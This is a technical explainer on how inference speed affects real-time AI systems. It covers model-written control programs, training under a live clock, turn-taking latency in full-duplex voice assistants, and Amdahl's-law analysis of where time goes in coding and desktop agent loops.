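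The experiments are more informative and cover 27 standard control tasks, from balancing a pole and playing Pong to making a simulated humanoid walk. The large model starts with a simple program for each task, proposes up to 30 revisions per run, and keeps a revision only if it raises the score in trial runs. The final program can't use a network or load a trained model, and the final test uses starting conditions that weren't in the trial runs.

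| Method | Average score (0 to 1) | Time to run all tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting programs | 0.204 | – |
| SemIf-4B, a decision model similar to Jev | 0.239 | 73.6 hours |
| PPO, a neural network trained by trial and error | 0.656 | 147 seconds |
| Programs by Claude Opus 5 | 0.728 | 96 seconds |

Opus 5's programs ran on an ordinary processor, while the other two methods ran on a GPU. Writing the programs took 23 hours of model sessions. SemIf-4B had no training on these tasks, so its low score isn't surprising.

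The simulated tasks wait for each action, so none of these scores measures the benefit of acting sooner. They do show that a program that runs almost instantly can retain much of a large model's skill. In a separate test, Zheng, Ren and He had the language model GLM-5.3 balance the pole by choosing every move itself. It achieved a perfect score over 500 moves, but it took 9.4 hours, more than a minute per move, so a real pole would have fallen long before the first move.

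Programs written by models handle some tasks better than others. Opus 5's programs averaged 0.864 on tasks with a short list of possible actions and 0.633 on tasks that need continuous control, such as walking. Wen and colleagues found a similar difference when R1 wrote programs for their games. At 16,000 tokens per step, its programs scored 0.96 in Freeway, where code can check every route across the road, but only 0.23 in Snake and 0.46 in Overcooked. A typical Snake program looked five moves ahead and missed dangers beyond that. In Overcooked, a program holding an onion stood idle when all the pots were full, although it could have put the onion down and served the soup. However, R1 wrote these programs while the game was running, and hours of testing beforehand might have fixed some of the faults.

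### Training under a live clock

A large model can also learn to manage its own time. Schneider and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing traffic. They made three changes to the usual training with a paused clock:

- **Live games.** The game advances after a fixed number of tokens, as in Real-Time Reasoning Gym.
- **New observations during reasoning.** Each change in the game enters the model's context immediately, so the model can change its mind before it acts.
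- **Rising time pressure.** Training starts at 1,600 tokens per step, and the allowance shrinks by a constant percentage every 40 rounds of training. To get down to 50 tokens over 640 rounds, each cut is about 20%.

Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time and measured the share of the possible reward that the model earned in Snake:

| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
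| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paused clock | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Live games | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Live games and new observations | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| All three changes | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

With 200 tokens per step, live games and new observations together raise the score from 0.16 to 0.94, and rising time pressure adds nothing. With 100 tokens, new observations make little difference, probably because there isn't enough time to use them, but rising time pressure raises the score from 0.57 to 0.90. The improvement largely carries over to a version of Snake not used in training, where the score at 200 tokens rises from 0.17 to 0.89.

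The failures in Frogger show what the model had been missing. In a version that neither agent had trained on, where the frog has to cross the road and come back, the agents won this share of games:

| Training | 400 tokens per step | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paused clock | 49.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| All three changes | 94.6% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 69.3% |

The agent trained with a paused clock lost only when a car hit it while it was still computing its next move, never because it chose a bad one. It had learned how to play, but its training gave it no incentive to act quickly.

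This is the strongest evidence that losses from delay aren't always due to a lack of speed. At 50 tokens per step, making the paused-clock agent eight times as fast would have raised its success rate from zero to 49%, while better training raised it to 69% without any speed-up.

Always answering in time isn't enough either. Schneider and colleagues also trained a version that had to do this. Cars never hit it while it was thinking, but at 50 tokens per step it made a fatal move in 76% of games and won 24%. The better agent had learned to think longer when it was safe.

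AgileThinker did poorly in this comparison. It was built on the paused-clock version of Qwen3-4B and earned an average of 18% of the reward on the unfamiliar tasks, no more than that model earned alone. Running two copies of a small model may not help much if neither has learned to act under time pressure.

Speed still mattered after training, but doubling it from 50 to 100 tokens per step helped the live-trained agent far more than the paused-clock agent. The live-trained agent's success rate in Frogger rose from 69% to 88%, while the paused-clock agent's rose by at most 0.3 percentage points.

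### What still has to be fast

Part of the performance an agent loses to delay therefore comes from how it is trained and organised. Most of these methods shift the need for speed from the large model to a smaller component, which may be V3, Jev, a set of rules or a short program. If that component is too slow or too weak, a good plan doesn't help it much. For instance, MiMo v2.6 Ultra Speed received the same TORSI instructions as Jev and improved only from 5.95 to 7.30.

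The slow component often benefits from speed too. When the time per step doubled from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, AgileThinker's score rose from 0.58 to 0.77, partly because R1 got further with its plan.

The evidence also comes from narrow tasks that an agent can practise many times. TORSI needs games that it can save and replay, and it writes separate instructions for each type of game. Schneider and colleagues' training requires control over how fast the world moves, which is possible only in a simulator, and they tested it on only one small model in simple two-dimensional games. Robots that fold shirts repeat the same task with similar shirts.

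Preparing for a situation nobody has seen before is much harder. If a computer system fails in a new way, engineers won't have instructions or a tested program for that failure, and a quick model may not be able to diagnose it. A person or a large model then has to work out the cause during the outage, and if a large model does it, its speed matters again. Spoken assistants that pair a quick conversational model with a slower one in the background have the same difficulty when a caller asks something only the slower model can answer.

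## Real-time spoken conversation

A caller who asks a question expects the answer to begin within a fraction of a second. People answer each other this quickly without thinking about it. Voice assistants have mostly taken longer, partly because their models are slow and partly because of how developers connect those models.

### How quickly people reply

In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) compared informal conversation in ten languages, from major world languages to those of small indigenous communities. They timed the gap between yes-or-no questions and their answers, counting it as negative when the answer began before the question ended. The mean gap was 208 milliseconds, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Japanese speakers were the fastest, at 7 milliseconds, and Danish the slowest,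 at 469, so every language was within roughly a quarter of a second of the mean.

The figure depends on what researchers count. Language Log's *Speaker-change offsets* quotes a median of only 100 milliseconds from the same study. Its own check of every speaker change in a much larger collection of telephone calls found a median of 130 milliseconds between men and 30 between women. *Human turn-taking development* reports an average of 59 milliseconds from a later study of 24 languages.

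All these gaps are much shorter than the time a person needs to prepare even one word. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, give approximate times for each step when someone sees a picture and names it:

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Settling on the concept | 175 ms |
| Finding the word | 75 ms |
| Retrieving its sounds | 80 ms |
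| Arranging them into syllables | 125 ms |
| Preparing to pronounce them | 145 ms |
| Total | 600 ms |

Three words take about 900 milliseconds, and a simple sentence about 1,500.

Most replies also begin too soon for people to be waiting for silence. Some consonants contain silences of up to 180 milliseconds, so a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise that speech has stopped. Choosing between two replies that are already prepared takes another 350 milliseconds. Someone who waited for silence would therefore take about 550 milliseconds to reply, but between 70% and 82% of replies begin within 500 milliseconds.

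Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners predict how a turn will end and start planning their reply while the other person is still talking. As evidence, they describe a quiz experiment in which researchers recorded participants' brain activity. The answer became clear early in some questions and only in the last few words of others. Activity associated with producing speech appeared within half a second of that point, even if the question had more than a second left. The listener then holds the reply until the speaker's grammar and intonation indicate that the turn is ending.

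A late reply can also suggest bad news, because gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before refusals and other unwelcome answers. In one recorded call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers "Probably not" himself. If people interpret a machine's pauses the same way, they may mistake slow computing for doubt.

### Three designs and their delays

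OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes three generations of voice systems. The original ChatGPT Voice was a cascade, in which one model transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read it aloud. Advanced Voice Mode replaced the three with a single model that takes in and produces audio. It still worked in turns, so it couldn't start replying until a separate turn detector signaled that the user had finished. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time, and it needs no turn detector.

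Turn detectors have often worked by waiting for a set length of silence. Stanford HAI's *Is It My Turn Yet?* gives a typical threshold of 700 to 1,000 milliseconds. The budgets below use 700 milliseconds, and their other times are invented but plausible.

| | Cascade | Turn-based speech model | Full-duplex model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting for silence | 700 ms | 700 ms | – |
| Waiting for the current slice of audio to end | – | – | up to 200 ms |
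| Transcription | 150 ms | – | – |
| First words of the reply | 500 ms | 300 ms | 100 ms |
| Turning text into speech | 150 ms | – | – |
| Network | 100 ms | 100 ms | 100 ms |
| Total | 1,600 ms | 1,100 ms | up to 400 ms |
| Total with every model ten times as fast | 880 ms | 830 ms | up to 310 ms |

Making every model ten times as fast cuts the cascade's delay by nearly half, but the turn-based speech model's by only a quarter. Both still take more than 800 milliseconds to respond, because faster computing doesn't shorten the silence they wait for before replying.

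Shortening the silence threshold makes the system interrupt people. OpenAI says its older models could mistake a brief pause or a background noise for the end of a turn. Levinson and Torreira cite a finding that when a speaker pauses and then continues, the silence is on average about 140 milliseconds longer than the silence between different speakers. A detector that measures only silence therefore can't reliably tell whether someone has finished or is thinking, whatever its threshold.

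A better detector can help without changes to the rest of the system. *HiThink Turn* (2026) describes a cascade with a trained controller that examines speech in 240-millisecond chunks and judges what the user intends. The cascade's average response time was 0.625 seconds, including 0.16 seconds for the controller's computation. A test of interruptions compared two rules for when the system should react. One waited until the controller judged that the user wanted a response, and the other also reacted as soon as the controller recognised an interruption. The second rule cut the average decision time from 3.4 seconds to 1.3 and raised the success rate from 89% to 98%. The controller's predictions were identical under both rules, so none of the improvement came from faster inference.

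Full-duplex models, which can listen while they speak, have existed since at least 2024, when the French lab Kyutai released Moshi. Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models*, which announces a newer system, describes Moshi and its successors PersonaPlex and Nemotron VoiceChat as smaller models designed for low latency rather than intelligence.

### Slices of 200 milliseconds

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded in 2025 by former OpenAI researchers, previewed its own full-duplex system in May 2026. In this system, an interaction model called TML-Interaction-Small talks with the user, and a background model handles longer reasoning, web searches and other tool use.

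The interaction model divides time into what the company calls micro-turns. It takes in 200 milliseconds of sound, video or text, generates 200 milliseconds of speech or text, and repeats. It can also output silence, so it can listen through several slices, say "mm-hmm" in one, and go back to listening. If the user starts talking over it, the user's words arrive in the next slice, and the model can stop. A turn-based model takes in nothing new while it speaks unless another component interrupts it.

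This design depends on fast inference in a way that a turn-based system doesn't. On average, each slice has to satisfy

time to process the input + time to generate the output ≤ 200 milliseconds.

A turn-based model that is 10% too slow starts its reply a little late, but a full-duplex model that needs 220 milliseconds to process each 200-millisecond slice falls further behind with every slice. After a minute, it would be responding to what the user said more than five seconds earlier.

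The limit restricts how large the model can be. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion weights but uses only 12 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second reads those 12 billion in 1.5 milliseconds. If a slice requires 20 passes through the model, reading the weights takes 30 milliseconds, well within the limit. A model with 100 billion active weights would need 250 milliseconds and miss the deadline. By the earlier estimates for splitting a model over several chips, eight chips would cut that to about 71 milliseconds, but each conversation would cost more to serve.

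Thinking Machines Lab reports this kind of limit. It has larger pretrained models and expects interaction to improve with size, but says they are "currently too slow to serve in this setting". In July it released Inkling, a model with 41 billion active weights, and the announcement, *Inkling* (2026), still called the interaction system a preview. Even the current interaction model needed changes to the serving software, because ordinary software spends a lot of time setting up each request, and a conversation in 200-millisecond slices makes 300 requests a minute. The company's server keeps the conversation in the GPU's memory and adds each new slice to it.

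Once a model can keep up with the slices, making it faster only slightly reduces the delay before it replies. The larger benefit is that a bigger model can run within the same 200 milliseconds.

### Measuring the gap between turns

Thinking Machines Lab tested its system on Full-Duplex-Bench, which it calls FD-bench. Version 1 checks whether a model stays quiet when the user pauses, replies when the user finishes, stops when interrupted, and makes small listening noises, called backchannels, at suitable moments. The test is fairly small, with 353 recordings for pauses, 200 for interruptions, 119 for ordinary changes of speaker and 55 for backchannels, according to *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026).

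*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model responds when other sound overlaps with its speech. The user may interrupt or say "uh-huh", someone may talk to a third person, or there may be voices in the background. A good system stops when the user interrupts and keeps speaking in the other cases.

| System and reasoning setting | Turn-taking latency (version 1) | Average score (version 1.5) |
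| --- | --- | --- |
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 0.57 s | 54.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 s | 48.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 0.94 s | 45.5 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal | 1.18 s | 46.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest | 1.63 s | 47.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni | 2.14 s | 39.0 |

The interaction model replied in 0.40 seconds, about a third of the time OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.0 took at minimal reasoning but still about twice the average gap between human speakers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was only 0.17 seconds slower, so a short delay doesn't require a full-duplex model.

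Low latency doesn't account for most of the difference in the version 1.5 scores. GPT-Realtime-1.5 replied twice as fast as GPT-Realtime-2.0 at minimal reasoning but scored only 1.5 points higher. GPT-Realtime-2.0 scored one point higher at its slower setting than at minimal reasoning. Among the six rows below the interaction model, latency varies almost fourfold, but no score exceeds 54.3. The interaction model is slightly faster than the fastest of them and scores 23.5 points higher. Its architecture and training are more likely to explain that lead. However, the systems come from different companies and differ in many ways, and Thinking Machines Lab published the comparison itself.

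The latency figures can also understate the delay before a useful answer. *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics* (2026) points out that version 1 counts any sound the model makes before the user's turn ends as a delay of zero. A backchannel just before the end can lower the average, and full-duplex models can produce these while turn-based models can't. The measure also stops at the start of the reply, so a model that says "good question" after 0.4 seconds and gives the answer three seconds later is recorded as having a delay of 0.4 seconds.

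### Speaking without waiting for a turn

Some requests don't fit into turns. Suppose a user points a camera at themselves and asks an assistant to count their push-ups aloud. A turn-based assistant may say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, however fast its model is, because its turn detector is waiting for the user to speak again.

Thinking Machines Lab made two tests of this kind and adapted three others. TimeSpeak checks whether the model speaks at times the user has chosen, as when someone practising breathing asks for a reminder every four seconds. CueSpeak requires it to speak while the user is still talking, for example to supply the right word whenever the user slips into another language. In both, another language model grades the response, which has to be right and on time to get any credit. The company shows the scores in a chart, and *Native Interaction Models* (2026), a set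 of reading notes on the system, gives them as numbers:

| Test | What the model has to do | TML-Interaction-Small | GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeSpeak | Speak at chosen times | 64.7% | 4.3% |
| CueSpeak | Respond while the user talks | 81.7% | 2.9% |
| RepCount-A | Count repeated movements in a video | 35.4% | 1.3% |
| ProactiveVideoQA | Answer when the video shows the answer | 33.5 | 25.0 |
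| Charades | Say when an action starts and stops | 32.4% | 0% |

Thinking Machines Lab says that the other models it tested, including those with more reasoning, did about as badly or worse. The gains are largest on the tests of spoken cues and chosen times, and the video results are much weaker. On RepCount-A, which accepts a count within one of the right number, the interaction model was correct only about a third of the time. On ProactiveVideoQA, a model that never speaks scores 25.0. GPT-Realtime-2.0 only matched that score, and the interaction model beat it by only 8.5 points.

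These near-zero scores reflect how companies connect their models more than what the models can recognise. Thinking Machines Lab designed CueSpeak so that a full score requires talking over the user, which a turn-based system cannot do. A developer could give such a system a timer for the breathing exercise, or send it a video frame every half-second and ask whether the person has finished another push-up. AURA, a research prototype mentioned in the announcement, does something similar by adding speech recognition and synthesis to a video model that chooses when to produce text. Each extra component makes one more behaviour possible, while an interaction model can learn many behaviours together.

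Even when a system can speak unprompted, its speed still affects how well it does. Charades scores a model by dividing the time its interval overlaps the true one by the total time the two intervals cover. If an action lasts from second 5 to second 10 and the model says "start" and "stop" one second late, the overlap is four seconds out of six, a score of 67%. With a delay of 0.4 seconds, the score rises to 85%, even though the model recognised the action equally well in both cases.

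### What reasoning costs in a conversation

Several systems on Full-Duplex-Bench let developers choose how much the model reasons before it speaks. Comparing these settings shows how much quality drops when the model replies faster. The table adds results from two tests that use spoken problems. Audio MultiChallenge tests whether a model follows instructions over a whole conversation, and Big Bench Audio tests reasoning.

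| Model and reasoning setting | Turn-taking latency | Audio MultiChallenge | Big Bench Audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal | 1.18 s | 37.6% | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest | 1.63 s | 48.5% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 0.57 s | 26.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 0.94 s | 36.1% | 96.6% |

Raising GPT-Realtime-2.0 from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest adds 0.45 seconds of latency and 10.9 percentage points on Audio MultiChallenge. Its 96.6% on Big Bench Audio comes from the second-highest setting. The added delay is probably longer on difficult questions, because the latency test mostly measures how soon a model takes its turn, not how long it works on a hard problem. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a news report on the model's release, gives the time to first audio as 1.12 seconds at minimal reasoning and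 2.33 seconds at high.

If the extra 0.45 seconds all goes to generating reasoning tokens, generating them four times as fast would reduce it to 0.11 seconds, and the model could give its more careful answers after 1.29 seconds instead of 1.63. It would still be slower than a person, because the other 1.18 seconds would remain.

When a model can't respond fast enough for spoken conversation, developers generally fall back on a smaller one. *Building for Voice In, Visuals Out*, a commentary on voice products, describes ChatGPT's older voice mode as far less capable than the leading text models of the same period.

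### Handing the hard questions to another model

A second model can do the reasoning while the first keeps talking, much as AgileThinker combined a slow planner with a quick player. In Thinking Machines Lab's system, the interaction model sends the background model the whole conversation rather than a single question. The background model returns results as it produces them, and the interaction model brings them into the conversation at a suitable moment. On Big Bench Audio, the interaction model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model, close to its rivals' scores at high reasoning settings. However, the 0.40-second latency measures how soon the interaction model begins to speak, so it doesn't include the wait for the background model's better answers.

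OpenAI's GPT-Live, launched in ChatGPT in July 2026, divides the work in the same way. The voice model takes in sound continuously and chooses many times per second whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or call a tool. At launch, it passed harder questions to GPT-5.5.

Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that OpenAI sends audio between the user and the voice model on one path and handles everything else on another. A slow web search can therefore delay its own result but can't make the voice stutter. In long conversations, the model's context eventually fills up, and shortening it takes time. OpenAI prepares a second copy of the voice model with the shortened context while the first copy keeps talking, then switches over.

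Each piece of audio has to arrive on schedule, so a machine's total output is a poor guide to how many callers it can serve. OpenAI instead asks how many conversations a system can carry before any falls behind. In trials on real calls, a supporting component reached its limit sooner than expected, and delays built up even though the GPUs were not the bottleneck. Distance from users also added delay, so OpenAI moved some of its computing closer to them.

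None of this makes the background model's answer arrive sooner. The voice model can keep the exchange going for a while, but Uberti and Malkani write that it "cannot hide an arbitrarily slow response". The user's wait for a useful answer is roughly

delegation delay = routing + reading the conversation + reasoning and writing + tool calls.

Suppose a traveller asks whether a delayed flight will still make its connection. The background model needs a one-second lookup, 500 reasoning tokens and a 50-token answer. Ignoring other delays, that takes about 11.2 seconds at 54 tokens per second, the standard speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 seconds at 750 tokens per second. The average turn in human conversation lasts about 1.7 seconds, so "Let me check that flight for you" could fill the shorter wait. To fill 11 seconds, the voice model would have to make small talk, and the traveller might ask something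 else before the answer came.

OpenAI also reduces the delay by opening a session with the background model when a call begins, so that the model has read the initial context before the first hard question. It also adjusts the amount of reasoning, the length of answers and the number of tool calls. Reading the context early doesn't reduce the quality of answers, but cutting the reasoning may. A faster background model would make that cut less necessary.

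Developers have faced the same choice since September, when OpenAI opened GPT‑Live‑1 to other companies at $0.05 per minute and let them choose the background model (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). OpenAI suggests its Luna model for frequent, simple tasks such as scheduling, and GPT-6 Astra for complicated customer problems.

### Newer systems and outside tests

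OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scores 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, a later version of the turn-based model in the tables above. *One model talks, another one thinks* reports that human raters favoured GPT-Live-1 over Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time in matched conversations of five to ten minutes. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of full-duplex speech, because GPT-Live-1 also has a stronger model behind it.

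Agora, a company that tests voice systems on real devices, notes that OpenAI didn't publish an end-to-end delay for GPT-Live at launch. Uberti and Malkani say only that GPT-Live responds in less than a second.

The best systems score close to 100% on the usual test of turn-taking. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which uses part of Full-Duplex-Bench, lists StepAudio 3 Realtime at 98.9% and Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus at 98.4%. These scores suggest that several companies have built systems that can handle pauses and interruptions, at least in short recordings. They aren't comparable with Thinking Machines Lab's 77.8, which comes from a different selection of tasks.

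A system needs more than good turn-taking to lead a broader ranking. In June, before GPT-Live came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced an index that gives equal weight to spoken reasoning, turn-taking and customer-service tasks. GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2% on its high reasoning setting. None of the three parts directly measures how long the user waits, so extra reasoning can raise a system's score with no penalty for the delay.

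Newer tests also penalise replies that come too soon. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) measures how quickly a model responds and how far its timing is from a human's in the same situation, whether earlier or later. When a user says "uh-huh", a model that stops talking immediately gets a worse score than one that continues.

The language-learning company Speak found that GPT-Live-1 interrupted students almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems, because it gave them more time to think. A student searching for a word in a new language may pause for several seconds, and a tutor that answers after 200 milliseconds would interrupt them mid-sentence.

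## Agent loops, tools and the people who wait

Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug waits for a series of model replies, because the agent works in a loop. The model decides what to do, a tool does it, and the model reads the result and decides again. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, looks for relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs tests, which takes dozens of requests to the model. A small delay in each reply can add minutes to the task. But a faster model does not reduce the time the tools take or the time a person spends checking the result.

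### Amdahl's law

Alderson gives rough figures for one turn of such an agent. At 50 tokens per second, the model takes 40 seconds, the tools 15 and the user's review 10, for a total of 65. At 250 tokens per second, the model takes 8 seconds while the tools and review still take 25, for a total of 33, so a model five times as fast roughly halves the length of the turn.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general argument in 1967, about adding processors to a computer. Let f be the share of the time that gets faster, and k the factor by which it does. The remaining share, 1 − f, takes as long as before, while f shrinks to f ÷ k. The new time is therefore (1 − f) + f ÷ k of the old one, and

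speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k).

With k = 14, the most that Ultrafast offers for GPT-5.6 Sol, the law gives:

| Share of time spent writing tokens | A 100-minute task takes | Speed-up | Limit at infinite speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 53.6 min | 1.9× | 2× |
| 90% | 16.4 min | 6.1× | 10× |
| 99% | 8.1 min | 12.4× | 100× |

The limit in the last column is 1 ÷ (1 − f), because f ÷ k approaches zero as k grows. If writing tokens takes up half of a task's time, no chip can make the task more than twice as fast. Each further gain in model speed also saves less time than the last. In the table's 90% case, the total falls from 100 minutes to 16.4, but tools and people still take 10 of those minutes, so an even faster model can save at most another 6.4.

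### Where the time goes

The value of f varies a lot between agents. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, analysed logs of 43 people's everyday use of Claude Code and Codex, mostly for research on computer systems. An average request took 4.3 minutes, with 8.8 calls to the model and 10.8 to tools. The model accounted for 41% of the time and tools for about 60%. (The two overlap slightly.)

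In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on software repair tasks, each in its own isolated container. The model took 40% to 45% of the time, and tools took 13% to 24%. Most of the remaining time went to starting the containers, whose files averaged 3.5 gigabytes.

In other measurements, the model takes a larger share of the time. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, used Claude Code with two open models on five benchmarks, from data analysis to web research. *SPORK* (2026) measured agents that query company databases or search the web. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, timed two agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. The last column of the table below assumes all of the model's time shrinks 14-fold.

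| Work | Model's share | Tools' share | Speed-up at k = 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday coding | 41% | 60% | 1.6× |
| Software repair in containers | 40–45% | 13–24% | 1.6–1.7× |
| Database and web agents | at most 63–84% | 16–37% | at most 2.4–4.5× |
| Five benchmarks with open models | 71–98% | 2–29% | 3–11× |
| Operating a desktop computer | 94–99% | 1–3% | 8–12× |

Some of these differences come from the set-up. Yuan and colleagues ran their models on two older GPUs, at around 30 tokens per second in some tests, and a slow model takes up more of the total time. People who use agents at work also ask them to run long builds and experiments, which benchmarks tend to leave out. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, only 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but those calls made up 85% of tool time.

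A few long requests in the logs account for most of the hours, so averages are a poor guide to a typical request. Half the requests needed 0.3 seconds of tool time or less, and the median request took 38 seconds from start to finish. A faster model would noticeably shorten most requests but barely shorten the long ones.

Measured tool time can also include time spent on model output or waiting for people. When an agent hands part of its work to a second agent, both Zhu and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues count that as a tool call, although much of it is a model writing tokens. For Codex, the tool was not running for 19% of the measured tool time, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that the longest of these gaps were spent waiting for people to approve commands.

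Much of the model's time passes before it starts writing, which limits the gain from faster output. A median Codex step produced 184 tokens at about 61 tokens per second, which takes three seconds, after a wait of about three seconds for the first token. Making the output 14 times as fast would cut such a step from 6.1 seconds to 3.3, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Yuan and colleagues found that writing took 91% to 98.6% of model time, but their models ran on their own server, with the earlier conversation already cached. Running more agents on that server pushed those caches out of memory, and each agent's output speed then fell by up to two thirds.

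Faster chips move the bottleneck elsewhere. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) compared the same agents on computers with a weaker and a stronger GPU. For a chemistry agent working on large molecules, calculating molecular shapes on the CPU took 85% of the time on one machine and 88% on the other, so the better GPU made little difference.

### A forty-minute desktop task

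One of the tasks that Abhyankar and colleagues traced was to create a user account for remote logins, with a given name and password and access to a single folder. Agent S2, one of the two desktop agents, succeeded after 50 steps, the most it could take, and needed more than 40 minutes. In each step:

1. The agent takes a screenshot.
2. GPT-4.1 plans the next action from the screenshot and the history of the task.
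3. A small vision model works out where on the screen to click.
4. The agent clicks or types.
5. GPT-4.1 looks at the new screen and judges whether the action worked.

If this task followed the agent's average over 39 tasks, the 40 minutes divide up as follows:

| Part of the work | Share | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 53.5% | 21.4 min |
| Judging the result | 33.6% | 13.4 min |
| Finding the place on the screen | 3.9% | 1.6 min |
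| Looking up advice at the start | 3.1% | 1.2 min |
| Screenshots, clicks and typing | 3.3% | 1.3 min |
| Unaccounted for | 2.6% | 1.1 min |

Models take up 94% of the time, so the task would take about five minutes if every model call were 14 times as fast. Speeding up only the writing of tokens would help less. Abhyankar and colleagues found that prefill, the reading of the prompt, makes up most of the time for planning and judging, because each prompt contains the screenshots and plans from all the earlier steps. If reading takes two thirds of that time, writing tokens 14 times as fast would save only 11 minutes, and the task would still take 29.

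Later steps also take up to three times as long as early ones because the prompt keeps growing, so reducing the number of steps would help more than speeding up each one. The best of the 16 agents that Abhyankar and colleagues evaluated took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as a person needs. These were 2025 systems, and current models may well take fewer steps, but each unnecessary step still uses both model time and tool time.

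### Shortening the rest of the loop

An agent can save time by running several tools at once. If three web searches take two, three and five seconds, running them one after another takes ten seconds, and running them together takes five. This works only when no call depends on another's result. For example, a test of an edit can't start before the edit exists. Agents miss some of these savings. Those in Zhu and colleagues' logs averaged 1.2 tool calls per step, so they mostly ran one tool at a time. Putting several commands into one script also saves the time the model would take to start a new reply after each command.

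Changing how the agent connects to the model can also save time. Over an ordinary web connection, the agent resends the whole growing conversation with every request (InfoQ, 2026). In February 2026, OpenAI added a mode that keeps one connection open and stores the history in the server's memory. OpenAI reported that early users saw up to 40% less latency, according to InfoQ.

Some systems start the next tool call before the model requests it. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea behind speculative decoding to whole actions. For example, while an agent waits for a web page, a small, fast model guesses what the page will say, and the system starts the search that would follow from that guess. When the page arrives, the agent works out its next search as usual. If that search is already running, the agent has a head start. If not, the system discards the early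 result, and only the work that went into the guess is wasted.

For a long task, Ye and colleagues derive the expected saving, which can be written as

share of time saved = (p ÷ (1 + p)) × (r ÷ (r + g)),

where p is the chance that the guess leads to the right next action, r is the average time a real action takes, and g is the average time a guess takes. If p is 55% and a guess takes a quarter as long as the action, the saving is 28%. Even perfect, instant guesses would save only half the time, because this version looks one step ahead, so that at best two steps take the time of one. In tests on chess, online shopping and web search, the guesses were right up to 55% of the time and cut the total by up to 20%.

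Making several guesses at once raises the chance that one is right, but every guess uses computing power. Wrong guesses also have to be harmless. An agent can look up a page it doesn't end up needing, but it can't safely place an order or delete a record on a guess. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) therefore allows early launches only for a fixed list of read-only actions. Coding agents could run speculative edits and tests in a copy of the project, though making the copy takes time. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) puts speculation inside the model's server so the conversation can stay in memory while the tool runs.

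All these methods reduce 1 − f, the fraction of time that faster inference doesn't shorten, and so raise the maximum overall speedup it can provide. If an agent spends 60 minutes running the model and 40 running tools, making the model 14 times faster cuts the total to about 44 minutes. Halving the tool time as well cuts it to about 24.

### An hour's work in nine minutes

Cerebras says an hour-long task can take just under nine minutes with GPT-5.6 Sol on its chips. That figure is 60 minutes divided by 6.9, the speed-up Cerebras reports on questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

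It doesn't assume that the whole hour is token generation. In that case a 14-fold faster model would finish in 4.3 minutes. Turning Amdahl's law around gives the share that it does assume:

f = (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ k).

If the overall speed-up is 6.9 and tokens are written 14 times faster (k = 14), then writing tokens takes up 92% of the original time (f). In the hour, that would be about 55 minutes of writing tokens and five minutes of everything else, and the faster service would cut the 55 minutes to four. If the standard service runs at 75 tokens per second, as Artificial Analysis has measured, rather than 54, then k is only 10 and f rises to 95%.

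That is realistic for exam questions, where, as Cerebras notes, most of the work is inference, but it is a poor guide to an hour-long task. At 16 seconds per exam question, GPT-5.6 Sol had little time for builds or test runs. With the 5.6-fold speed-up on professional tasks, an hour-long task would take 10.7 minutes. Cerebras says the baseline for that figure is the same model on OpenAI's standard service, but is less clear about the baseline for the exam.

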